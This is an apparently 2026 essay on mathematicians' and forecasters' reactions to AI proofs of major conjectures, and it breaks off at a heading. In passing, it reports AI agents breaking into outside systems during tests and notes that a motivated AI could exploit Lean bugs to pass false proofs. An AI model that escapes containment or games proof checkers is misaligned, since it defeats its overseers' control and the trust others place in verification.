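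In mathematics, the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems, and definitions and explanation earn almost no credit. That worked tolerably well while proving a hard theorem required a great deal of understanding. If a machine can produce theorems without that understanding, the reward system breaks down, which is why Bessis chose the subtitle "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Three months later Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". A few days before he spoke, Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet (Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*).

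Bessis made his argument before the year's largest results, and he quotes William Thurston, who had said much the same decades earlier. Both facts count against the suspicion that he was finding a new purpose for mathematicians just as they lost the old one. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité raises a better objection in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He mostly agrees with Bessis but denies that a theorem is only a stand-in for something else, because knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if nobody finds the proof illuminating. If an AI answered a question that had bothered him for years by working through a vast list of cases, he would be interested but would not regard the work as finished.

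Bessis's argument also assumes that people will keep supplying the definitions. Idrissi has seen little sign that models can build theories or judge which results a paper should be organised around, but that is one user's experience from before the November proof. Nobody yet knows how many new ideas the Riemann proof contains. If models learn to invent good definitions, Bessis may still be right about what mathematics is, but his argument will no longer show what is left for mathematicians to do.

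Hart accepts that within a few months AI became better than almost all humans at proving theorems, but she doesn't trust the AI companies' motives. She thinks they chose mathematics because people regard it, like chess, as the ultimate intellectual challenge, so success would attract investors and help fend off regulation. The 25 Fields medallists who signed a declaration in September, including Tao, had a related worry that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics.

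### Scott Aaronson and the warning signs

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist in Texas, had argued for years that critics underrated language models. He had also worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In September 2026 he admitted a different kind of error.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier computer scientists answered talk of an AI takeover by saying it would not come without warning. People would first see AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and then AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems, and that would be the time to panic. By September 2026 agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof a week before. Aaronson says his position, which he writes out as a scream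 of capital As, is "merely the conservative, skeptical position of 2006", honestly updated.

He also says that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes, and that "you and I were *wrong* about it". He means that he had misjudged how much AI would matter. He doesn't say he now expects the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts, and he writes that what the rest of people's lives will look like is still enormously uncertain. He expects that no one will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

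Aaronson's argument appeals to a test that people named before the event, which is better than deciding afterwards what should count as alarming. But the wording is his own, twenty years later, and he cites no text from 2006. The test may also have been a poor one, because people in 2006 probably assumed that a machine able to solve a Millennium problem could do nearly everything else as well. The machines of 2026 cannot, as Aaronson grants when he says that he still unloads the dishwasher. However, the break-ins, which were the other half of the test, don't depend on how AI's skill at mathematics carries over to other work. Others shared his alarm. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president that month to declare an AI "emergency".

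Two months later AI systems reached a central problem in Aaronson's own field. For a grid of four numbers, with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums of enormously many products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that make it quick to calculate. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later that day. Both show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the grid. Researchers had long regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

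Aaronson criticises OpenAI only mildly over Navier–Stokes, saying that some might call its late entry, with vastly greater resources, "unsportsmanlike". He agrees with Bessis and Idrissi about understanding. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

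### Why proofs persuaded people whom scores had not

AI systems had been setting records on mathematics tests for years. But the answers to test questions are already known, and a doubter can suspect that the questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. Nobody knew the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. Knuth had spent weeks on his own problem, so he could judge its difficulty better than he could have from any test score. This fits Aaronson's 2023 prediction that critics would change their minds one at a time.

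Reliable checking was just as important, because a wrong proof can look right even to the people who publish it. In February OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research problems. After experts commented, it was confident that at least five were correct, but it withdrew its claim about another that it had first thought was probably correct (OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026)). Settling such cases takes up experts' time and leaves room for argument. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that by August Astra was converting all ten of its new proofs into Lean and that, according to Alpöge, a public Claude model had reproduced about half of them within a day. In November Aaronson noted that no AI results with Lean certificates had needed retraction so far, while several without them had. He added that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a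 sufficiently motivated AI could exploit any that remain.

One checked success refutes the claim that a machine would never solve a research problem, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that machines would not solve such problems consistently. A test is better evidence about consistency than a list of successes, because a test includes the failures. The October release was a list of successes from a far larger number of attempts, most of which failed.

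Sutherland, who later helped to check the Riemann proof, had a further reason for caution about the summer's results. He told Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it gets a reputation for being hard, so some "hard" problems turn out to have easy solutions that nobody had looked for. That may well be true of some of the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős left behind. It is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians kept working on for 167 years because it was famous.

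## Which critics have conceded little, and on what grounds?

On 20 November 2026, the day Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians, denied that it was progress. The *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that the result drew on over a century of human work but failed to advance understanding in the same way.

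Other critics have also given up little since 2022, for different reasons. The linguist Emily Bender argues that a system built to predict text has no access to meaning, so more impressive text isn't evidence of understanding. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think people have misdescribed what AI has achieved in mathematics. Audrey Watters objects to the power that AI gives its owners, and says the objection holds whether or not AI works. Most of these critics also make factual claims about what AI can do, which new results can contradict.

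### The octopus on the telegraph cable

When GPT-2 was still a leading model, Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU is natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They distinguished form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers can intend to communicate with them. On this account, understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intent. If someone in a draughty room says "It's cold in here", a listener who can see the open window infers that the speaker wants it shut. A program trained on transcripts gets only the words, not the speaker's intent.

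Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and once it has learned to predict B's replies, it cuts the cable and poses as B. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages, and A supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to anything. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

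The argument also works without an octopus. Suppose someone swapped the words "left" and "right" in every text ever written. The patterns would be the same except that the two words had traded places, so "most people are right-handed" would become "most people are left-handed." Someone who had only the texts could learn every pattern in them and still not know which word referred to which hand. More text wouldn't help, because it would be swapped too.

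However, one labelled photograph would settle the matter. The learner already knows how "left" relates to "right", "clockwise" and "port", and lacks only a link to the world. Developers have since supplied many such links by training models on pictures, people's ratings of answers, and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, and allowed that language models might become important parts of a full solution. The chatbots of 2026 fall outside that restriction, so their successes can't refute the argument, and nobody can use it to show that they understand nothing.

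Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but given no compiler or examples of inputs and outputs. Reasoning training now supplies what that model lacked, the results of running the code. They also accepted that people can communicate about abstract worlds, such as computer file systems. A coding agent that opens a file, changes it and checks the result is in contact with what its words are about, at least in that small world.

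Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and that the octopus's language would "eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words refer to. They set no deadline, but their example of a person with sticks facing a bear has not been a good one. Later chatbots, including some trained almost entirely on text, tell such a person not to run, to look as large as possible and to make a noise.

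A defender of the octopus argument can reply that the chatbot is passing on what hikers wrote after meeting bears, while the octopus had overheard only two people's small talk. That reply doesn't explain a proof that nobody had written before. The argument is also weakest in mathematics, because prime numbers can't be seen, and people learn what they are mostly from definitions and worked examples, which a text can contain in full.

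### What Bender argues now

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the view its name in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They said that a language model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind.

Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader, went through the passage line by line in *🎯🦜* in October. He found the claim about the reader the hardest to accept, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. He was more willing to defend the claim about the world. He thinks it changes little that a chatbot can look up whether a train has left, because the train's state reaches the model as more text. But passengers who read a departure board also get the train's state as text, so if they understand it and the model doesn't, the difference must lie in what they already know about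 trains. New capabilities can count against the claim about the world, and GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC games are evidence against it, though only for small, predictable worlds.

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, a January article, that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text are separate and "all purpose-built", and putting them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She is right that a chess program and a protein predictor have little in common. But "purpose-built" no longer describes systems like Astra, which used the same model with different software around it to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and to master games it had never seen.

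Bender also makes a wider case against AI. In 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, and they present the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In its 8 September episode, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they discussed the motives behind Sam Altman's claim that the Singularity had begun, and behind essays on "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. On Mastodon in late August, Bender (2026) called for people to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" and firmly resist AI. Three weeks later Bender (2026) objected to the selling point that AI frees up time for important things, saying that this devalues the tasks people hand over. These are judgements about how to live and whom to trust, so a better model couldn't show that they were wrong, though it might make them harder to act on.

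### Chomsky and the stubborn John

The linguist Noam Chomsky published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* with Roberts and Watumull on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They called the chatbots "marvels of machine learning" and allowed that they could help with programming and light verse, but thought they had "ineradicable defects" because they predict without explaining. Anyone can predict that an apple will fall when a hand opens, but explaining the fall means saying that it would not have happened but for gravity, which requires knowing what could and couldn't have been the case.

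Chomsky and colleagues supported this by claiming that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". In Chomsky's theory, children learn a language from very little evidence because they are born able to learn only certain kinds of language. If the claim about programs is right, a program's success with English explains little about English, since the program would have done just as well with a language that no child could learn.

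Researchers can test this claim by training the same network on English and on an artificial language with a rule that no human language has, such as reversing every fourth word. The claim fails if the network learns English much more easily. A new capability could therefore count against this part of the essay, but it would leave open whether the network explains anything.

Readers can test one of the essay's examples themselves. Chomsky and colleagues thought a program might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The sentence about stubbornness actually means that other people can't reason with John. Current models interpret it correctly. The essay may be in their training data, but they also correctly interpret new sentences of the same kind, such as "The dog is too old to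 teach". Chomsky and colleagues also wrote that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". Models now give the usual grammatical explanation when asked, though they may have learned it from linguists' books, as students do.

The essay's other example is a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT listed other people's views and said it had none of its own. The essay compares this to the banality of evil, but it also says that programmers had restricted what ChatGPT could contribute to controversial discussions, so its refusal to take a position is poor evidence of what a network can do.

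Two days after the essay, Aaronson wrote in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that he needn't refute people who took language models for "a laughable fad" (quoted in Downes, 2023). He compared them to people who had dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993. That doesn't answer the claim about explanation, because a technology can change how everyone works without explaining anything. More relevant evidence came in 2026, when models built and tested their own simulations of the ARC games. That resembles the conjecture and criticism that Chomsky and colleagues called thinking, although researchers had supplied the procedure. The essay predates this work, so it isn't Chomsky's verdict on the systems of 2026.

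### Does a proof have to give anyone insight?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede accept that AI "is proving a lot of important mathematical conjectures" and describe the autumn's results as a dizzying sequence of breakthroughs, but they ask what a proof is for.

De Toffoli and Duede begin with the fact that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check every step. For most of history, whoever proved a new theorem also had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and use them elsewhere. Written proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but people can still rely on them, the usual explanation goes, because someone could in principle expand them into complete formal proofs. That made the formal proof look like the ideal. Now that AI produces formal proofs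 without passing on the ideas, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may need a new ideal, a proof that people can share, follow and learn from.

The mathematician Collas (2026) makes a similar point by calling the written proof a residue, the text left behind after mathematicians reach an understanding. Others rebuild that understanding by working through the text. Machines are bringing the effort of writing the text close to zero, but somebody still has to rebuild the understanding.

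But an older definition doesn't mention readers. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, goes back to David Hilbert, who about a century ago defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". A computer can check such a sequence, however long, and it can be a proof even if nobody understands it. By Hilbert's definition, people who call the Riemann result a proof are right. The introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's article calls their definition "radical" and new, which makes it a proposal about what mathematicians should value. They may be right about that, but it isn't a reason to put "proof" in quotation marks.

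Their point about taking nobody's word for a proof also partly undercuts their own argument. Few people can follow a long proof in a specialised field, so most mathematicians rely on the experts who have read it, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Anyone with enough computing power can run a proof-checker on the Riemann code. They still have to trust the checker, but several independently written ones agree. The bodies behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

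"Empty" also goes too far. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true, and all of them now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone can follow the proof. But Kevin Buzzard is still right to complain that nobody yet knows why the hypothesis is true.

A new capability could answer this objection more easily than any other in the group, because an AI could write a proof that people understand. AI systems have already done this on a smaller scale, for Donald Knuth's problem and the Jacobian conjecture. Even the Riemann proof was less daunting than it first appeared. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke, that the real length was about 60,000, and that Alpöge bet most of it was unnecessary.

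McBurnett quotes Terence Tao as asking mathematicians to care less about being first to a proof and more about "proof digestion". This remaining work includes explaining a result and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". If models learn to do that too, De Toffoli and Duede will have no complaint about the proofs themselves, but they could still ask whether mathematics is going well when people only read it.

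### Objections that don't depend on what AI can do

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its existence on 12 September, four days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof. Members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reports that by 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom use no AI in their research.

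The Association for Human Mathematics replied to OpenAI's October release the following day. It said that releasing over 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" (*Statements*, 2026). Mathematicians had not asked for the work, and an advisory group from which OpenAI claimed legitimacy had said that companies like it shouldn't test advanced problems on internal models. The association was asking who decides what mathematicians work on and how they publish it, and more correct theorems would not settle that question.

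The association's November statement concedes more about AI's abilities than it may seem to. It says that autonomous programs which investigate deep mathematical questions "are now instruments of power in scientific research". Programs could give someone that kind of power only if they could do mathematics, so the complaint becomes more pressing as the models improve.

The association made a weaker claim when it said that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the Riemann proof was correct. It wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the independent checks were complete. Nobody has full certainty about any long proof, and this one now has better support than most. The association's argument about power would be just as strong if the association accepted that the proof is correct.

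Watters also mixes a political objection with a factual one. In her talk on AI in education, three days after the Riemann announcement, she said that AI "remains a major societal problem" whether it works or not. She drew on David Noble, a historian of the automation of American industry after the war, who argued that engineers learn to anticipate what the people in power want, so that what they call progress serves owners and governments. If he was right, a more capable machine would serve the same people better.

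But Watters also told her audience that AI does not work as advertised, and that people who fear a superintelligence "vastly exaggerate" its capabilities. In the same talk she said she mostly doesn't keep up with developments because she is trying to stay offline. She would need to keep up to judge what AI can do, though not to object to who owns it.

Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, keep the two apart more carefully. They criticise both people who use the stochastic parrot only to dismiss the models and people who treat each improvement as a reason to revise the critique. For them the question is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They are particularly concerned with work that women have mostly done.

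Even so, a critic who weighs AI's harms has to know what AI can do. Suppose a school replaces half its mathematics teachers with a program. If the pupils learn less, the critic can object on behalf of the pupils as well as the teachers. If they learn more, the critic can still object that the teachers have lost their jobs and that a company controls the lessons, but has to explain to parents why those things matter more than their children's results.

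Critics in mathematics also mixed forecasts with objections of principle in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a June statement that the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The Next Web (2026) reports that it condemns the use of AI models for warfare and mass surveillance, an objection that doesn't depend on how well the models prove theorems. It also questions the companies' assumption that skill at proving theorems will carry over to general reasoning. Results from the next few years of models could confirm or refute that assumption.

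Several of the strongest opponents, including Sarah Hart, keep their opposition to AI separate from their judgement of what it can do. In September, 25 Fields medallists complained of a "severe misalignment" between the AI industry and mathematics because AI had just solved one of the subject's biggest problems, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Among members of the Association for Human Mathematics, 354 had not promised to keep AI out of their own research, so they remain free to find out for themselves what the models they oppose can do.

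## How much do these admissions tell us about what comes next?

Critics who remain sceptical while conceding one ability after another can be accused of moving the goalposts, or replacing each test that machines pass with a harder one. Computer scientists have long joked that AI is whatever machines can't do yet. Aaronson, in the September 2026 essay where he admitted his own error, called the habit a "neverending shell game". He describes a sceptic who once denied that AI could solve Millennium problems, but now says that of course it can and that nobody ever denied it. The sceptic promises to rethink everything when AI does some further thing. Aaronson expects AI to do it the following year, and expects the sceptic to break that promise too.

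His own test is to imagine sending the news of autumn 2026 back twenty years and ask whether he would have taken it for the beginning of a Singularity. He says he would have, and he allows himself "no backsies". That is a good rule for someone who remembers honestly what they thought, but it doesn't help a reader judge other people.

### When the charge is fair

To prove that a critic moved the goalposts, an accuser has to show that the critic named a criterion before machines met it, dropped it afterwards, and replaced it with one that doesn't follow from the critic's original argument. Without the last condition, the charge would also apply to critics whose second test followed from the same argument as their first.

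Yann LeCun is guilty of part of this. He doesn't appear to have withdrawn his 2022 remark that text could never teach a machine what happens to an object on a table when the table is pushed, and he owes readers a correction. But his later examples, such as clearing a dinner table, follow from his long-standing argument that intelligence needs experience of the physical world, so he didn't invent them to avoid correcting himself. François Chollet has a better defence, because he said in advance when he would stop making new tests.

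A critic can also reply that passing a test sometimes shows the test was poor. Chess is the standard example, because Deep Blue won at it but could do nothing else. The same reasoning applies to a Millennium problem only if the system that solved it is similarly limited. The podcaster Patel grants that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor". He also points out that it does practically everything much better than GPT-3 did. So a critic may say that the Millennium problems were a worse test of general intelligence than people assumed, but can't dismiss them the way Deep Blue's critics dismissed chess.

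A critic who decides that a test was poor after an AI passes it is also admitting that they misjudged what the task required. A critic who has done this five times should explain why their sixth test is any better.

Enthusiasts should face the same questions. Lambert (2026) notes in *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement) that the main risks people warned of in the 2023 and 2024 debates about AI safety and open models did not arrive on the dates they had forecast. It is fair to ask anyone who has since moved those dates whether the new ones follow from the old argument.

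### What a change of mind is worth as evidence

A remark that goes against the speaker's earlier position usually deserves more weight than one that fits it. Some invented numbers illustrate how much more weight it deserves, and on which questions.

Suppose the manager of a law firm can't read Polish and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a program can translate Polish contracts. One of her translators, who has praised every program of this kind, would praise this one 90 per cent of the time if it worked and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't. His praise is only one and a half times as likely if the program works, so it should raise her estimate from 50 per cent to 60. Another translator, who has scorned such programs for ten years, would say "I was wrong, it works" 40 per cent of the time if it worked and 2 per cent of the time if it didn't. That admission is twenty times as likely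 if the program works, so it should raise her estimate from 50 per cent to about 95.

She also wants to know whether a program will be negotiating contracts by itself within three years. She would put that at 30 per cent if today's program can translate well and at 10 per cent if it can't, which averages out at 20. The sceptic's admission raises her estimate to 29 per cent, an increase of nine points, compared with 45 points for her estimate that today's program can translate well. If she had already known that it could, the admission would not have changed her estimate for negotiation.

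| What the manager hears (all numbers invented) | The program can translate contracts | Programs will negotiate contracts within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% |
| The enthusiast praises it | 60% | 22% |
| The sceptic admits error | 95% | 29% |
| Her own tests leave no doubt | 100% | 30% |

The sizes depend on the numbers chosen, but the reason for the difference applies generally. The admission changes her view of the future only by changing her view of the present, so the strength of the link between the two limits its effect. She could reasonably think the link is stronger than 30 against 10, but she would need an argument for that, and the sceptic hasn't given her one.

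Now suppose that ten sceptics admit error after watching the same demonstration. Each would admit error half the time if the demonstration was impressive, and never otherwise. A working program would give an impressive demonstration 80 per cent of the time, and a bad one 4 per cent of the time, through a lucky choice of contract. (These figures produce the 40 and 2 per cent above.) Once the first sceptic admits error, the manager knows that the demonstration was impressive. The other nine admissions add no evidence, so she should remain 95 per cent confident that the program works. If the ten had each admitted error after trying the program on different contracts, she could be almost certain.

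Selection can weaken the evidence further. Suppose 200 sceptical translators each test the program on their own contracts, and a journalist quotes ten who changed their minds. If the program works, 40 per cent of them, or about eighty, will convert. If it doesn't, 5 per cent, or about ten, will convert anyway because their contracts happened to be easy. The journalist could therefore find at least ten converts slightly more than half the time even if the program were bad, so the article should raise the manager's confidence that it works only from 50 per cent to about 65. One conversion by a translator she had chosen beforehand would raise it to 89.

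Headlines also quote admissions selectively. On 19 November 2026 the defence news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline that added that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. The headline leaves out who was wrong and what they were wrong about, so a reader who repeats the quotation passes on the sentiment without the claim behind it.

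The sceptics who changed their minds between 2023 and 2026 provide better evidence than the translators at the shared demonstration. Bryan Caplan marked an exam, Donald Knuth had a problem he had been stuck on for weeks, and Daniel Litt had made a bet about papers in good journals. They judged different work at different times, so their admissions are fairly independent evidence that language models had become more capable than informed people expected. The later admissions matter less than they would have without Lean, because once several independent programs have checked a proof, a sceptic's admission adds little reason to believe the theorem. It can still help a layperson judge how hard the theorem was to prove.

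Someone who admits they badly misjudged the last three years of AI progress has given readers a reason to be careful with their view of the next three. Aaronson partly allows for this. He tells doubters that they no longer have to believe in arguments or extrapolations, but "only in the front-page news", which includes the Navier–Stokes proof and the break-ins. His further statement that the rest of people's lives will mostly revolve around AI is an extrapolation, though it may well be true.

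If specialists in several fields all underestimated AI progress, today's specialists may be making the same mistake about whatever they now think is far off. This inference is reasonable, but testing it requires counting the sceptical predictions that held up as well as those that failed, and a collection of admissions includes only the failures. Rodney Brooks's doubts about robots, for example, have mostly held up. Forecasts with dates and numbers are better evidence, because people can score all of them.

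### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He used his own March 2025 essay on the chance of AGI by 2030, and the forecasts he and others made for LEAP, a forecasting panel whose members include AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He added a large survey of AI researchers, the *AI 2027* scenario and the public statements of company leaders. These are his main comparisons:

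| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
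| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

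Superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. Expecting whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 would have been a good guide. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*, which many people dismissed as science fiction.

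The mathematics row is the most striking, since the researchers had published at leading conferences and their median forecast was off by about 28 years. Todd himself had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". That was a judgement about speed, and it was wrong within about fourteen months.

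Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread how scores rise on a hard test. Suppose a model solves 2 per cent of the problems and its odds of solving a problem double every three months. Over two years, its score will go from 2 to 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72 and 84 per cent. Someone who saw the rise from 2 to 4 and expected two more points each quarter would forecast 18 per cent after two years instead of 84.

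Most of the forecasters probably made the first mistake, which would have lowered their forecasts for mathematics, coding and task length together. The rows of the table are therefore less independent than they look. The table is strong evidence that people misjudged the trend of 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence that forecasters always guess too low. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

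The "almost everyone" in his title is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results, and the median forecast was mostly close. It was 40 per cent for FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7. It was somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, at 60 per cent against 72.6, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. So the median respondent expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later.

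Forecasts of AI's wider effects have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. An earlier analysis by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the research literature, and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

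### The optimists' errors

A concession from Sam Altman, on the other side, fits that split. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra, "I think it means we've all been too ambitious on timelines." According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Altman had expected disruption to come quickly after GPT-4 in 2023, but it did not. He blamed inertia, saying people "keep buying from the same company". His example was Blockbuster, the video rental chain, which kept its customers for some time after Netflix began posting DVDs. He said that changing people's behaviour was "much harder than the tech nerds realize", and admitted that he still does his email by hand, although he has Codex to do it.

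Altman conceded a mistake about the spread of AI. He did not say that the models were weaker than he had expected, and in the same conversation he said they were about to overtake the smartest people. He thinks wider adoption needs a product that changes how people use computers, as the iPhone did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a similar argument since 2025, although they would expect courts and hospitals to keep resisting AI after a better product arrives.

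His remark is also weak as an admission. He said "we've all", and The Next Web points out that he didn't say how far off the timelines are or which of OpenAI's own forecasts he now thinks wrong. The remark wasn't clearly against his interest either. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, which would make a chief executive reluctant to play down its prospects, but he presented the delay as good news that would make the transition "smoother and slower", which a frightened public might like to hear.

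The forecasters who expect superintelligence soonest have also had to revise their dates, sometimes later and sometimes earlier. By late 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many people, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had a model of AI progress that gave noticeably later dates than the scenario. The model forecast when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, while in the scenario this happens in 2027. Part of the gap existed from the start, because the scenario followed the year the group thought most likely, not its median. Three months later, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, to mid-2028.

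The lengthening of timelines in late 2025 could be treated as a vindication of the sceptics for only about a year. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027. They define it as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

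### One report and many revised forecasts

A report that METR published on 5 November did the most to change their minds. Its staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though any figure from 1.3 to three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 per cent.

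Others changed their forecasts within two weeks. The day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Dwarkesh Patel published a new forecast on 13 November. On 18 November, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was speeding up AI research much more than Davidson had realised.

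These revisions all depend on one measurement at one company. If the true figure were nearer 1.3 than two, the forecasts would all have to move back considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts are roughly right but overdue. He writes that the laboratories had been describing this pace for months, and that many people seem to be "fixing their failure to update previously". He also worries that others are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below a half.

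Karthik Tadepalli, one of the converts, wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November was less comfortable with it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that extra computing power for experiments also contributed to the acceleration. The more important objection is that METR measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. Even if every number in its report is right, the report contains no evidence about the next step, from AI that is excellent at AI research to AI that is excellent at everything. People who think superintelligence is far off mostly doubt that step, because it may need data that nobody can collect inside a laboratory.

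Davidson makes a similar division but concludes more from the report, taking it as strong evidence that AI will soon do all the work of AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

### Patel's new forecast

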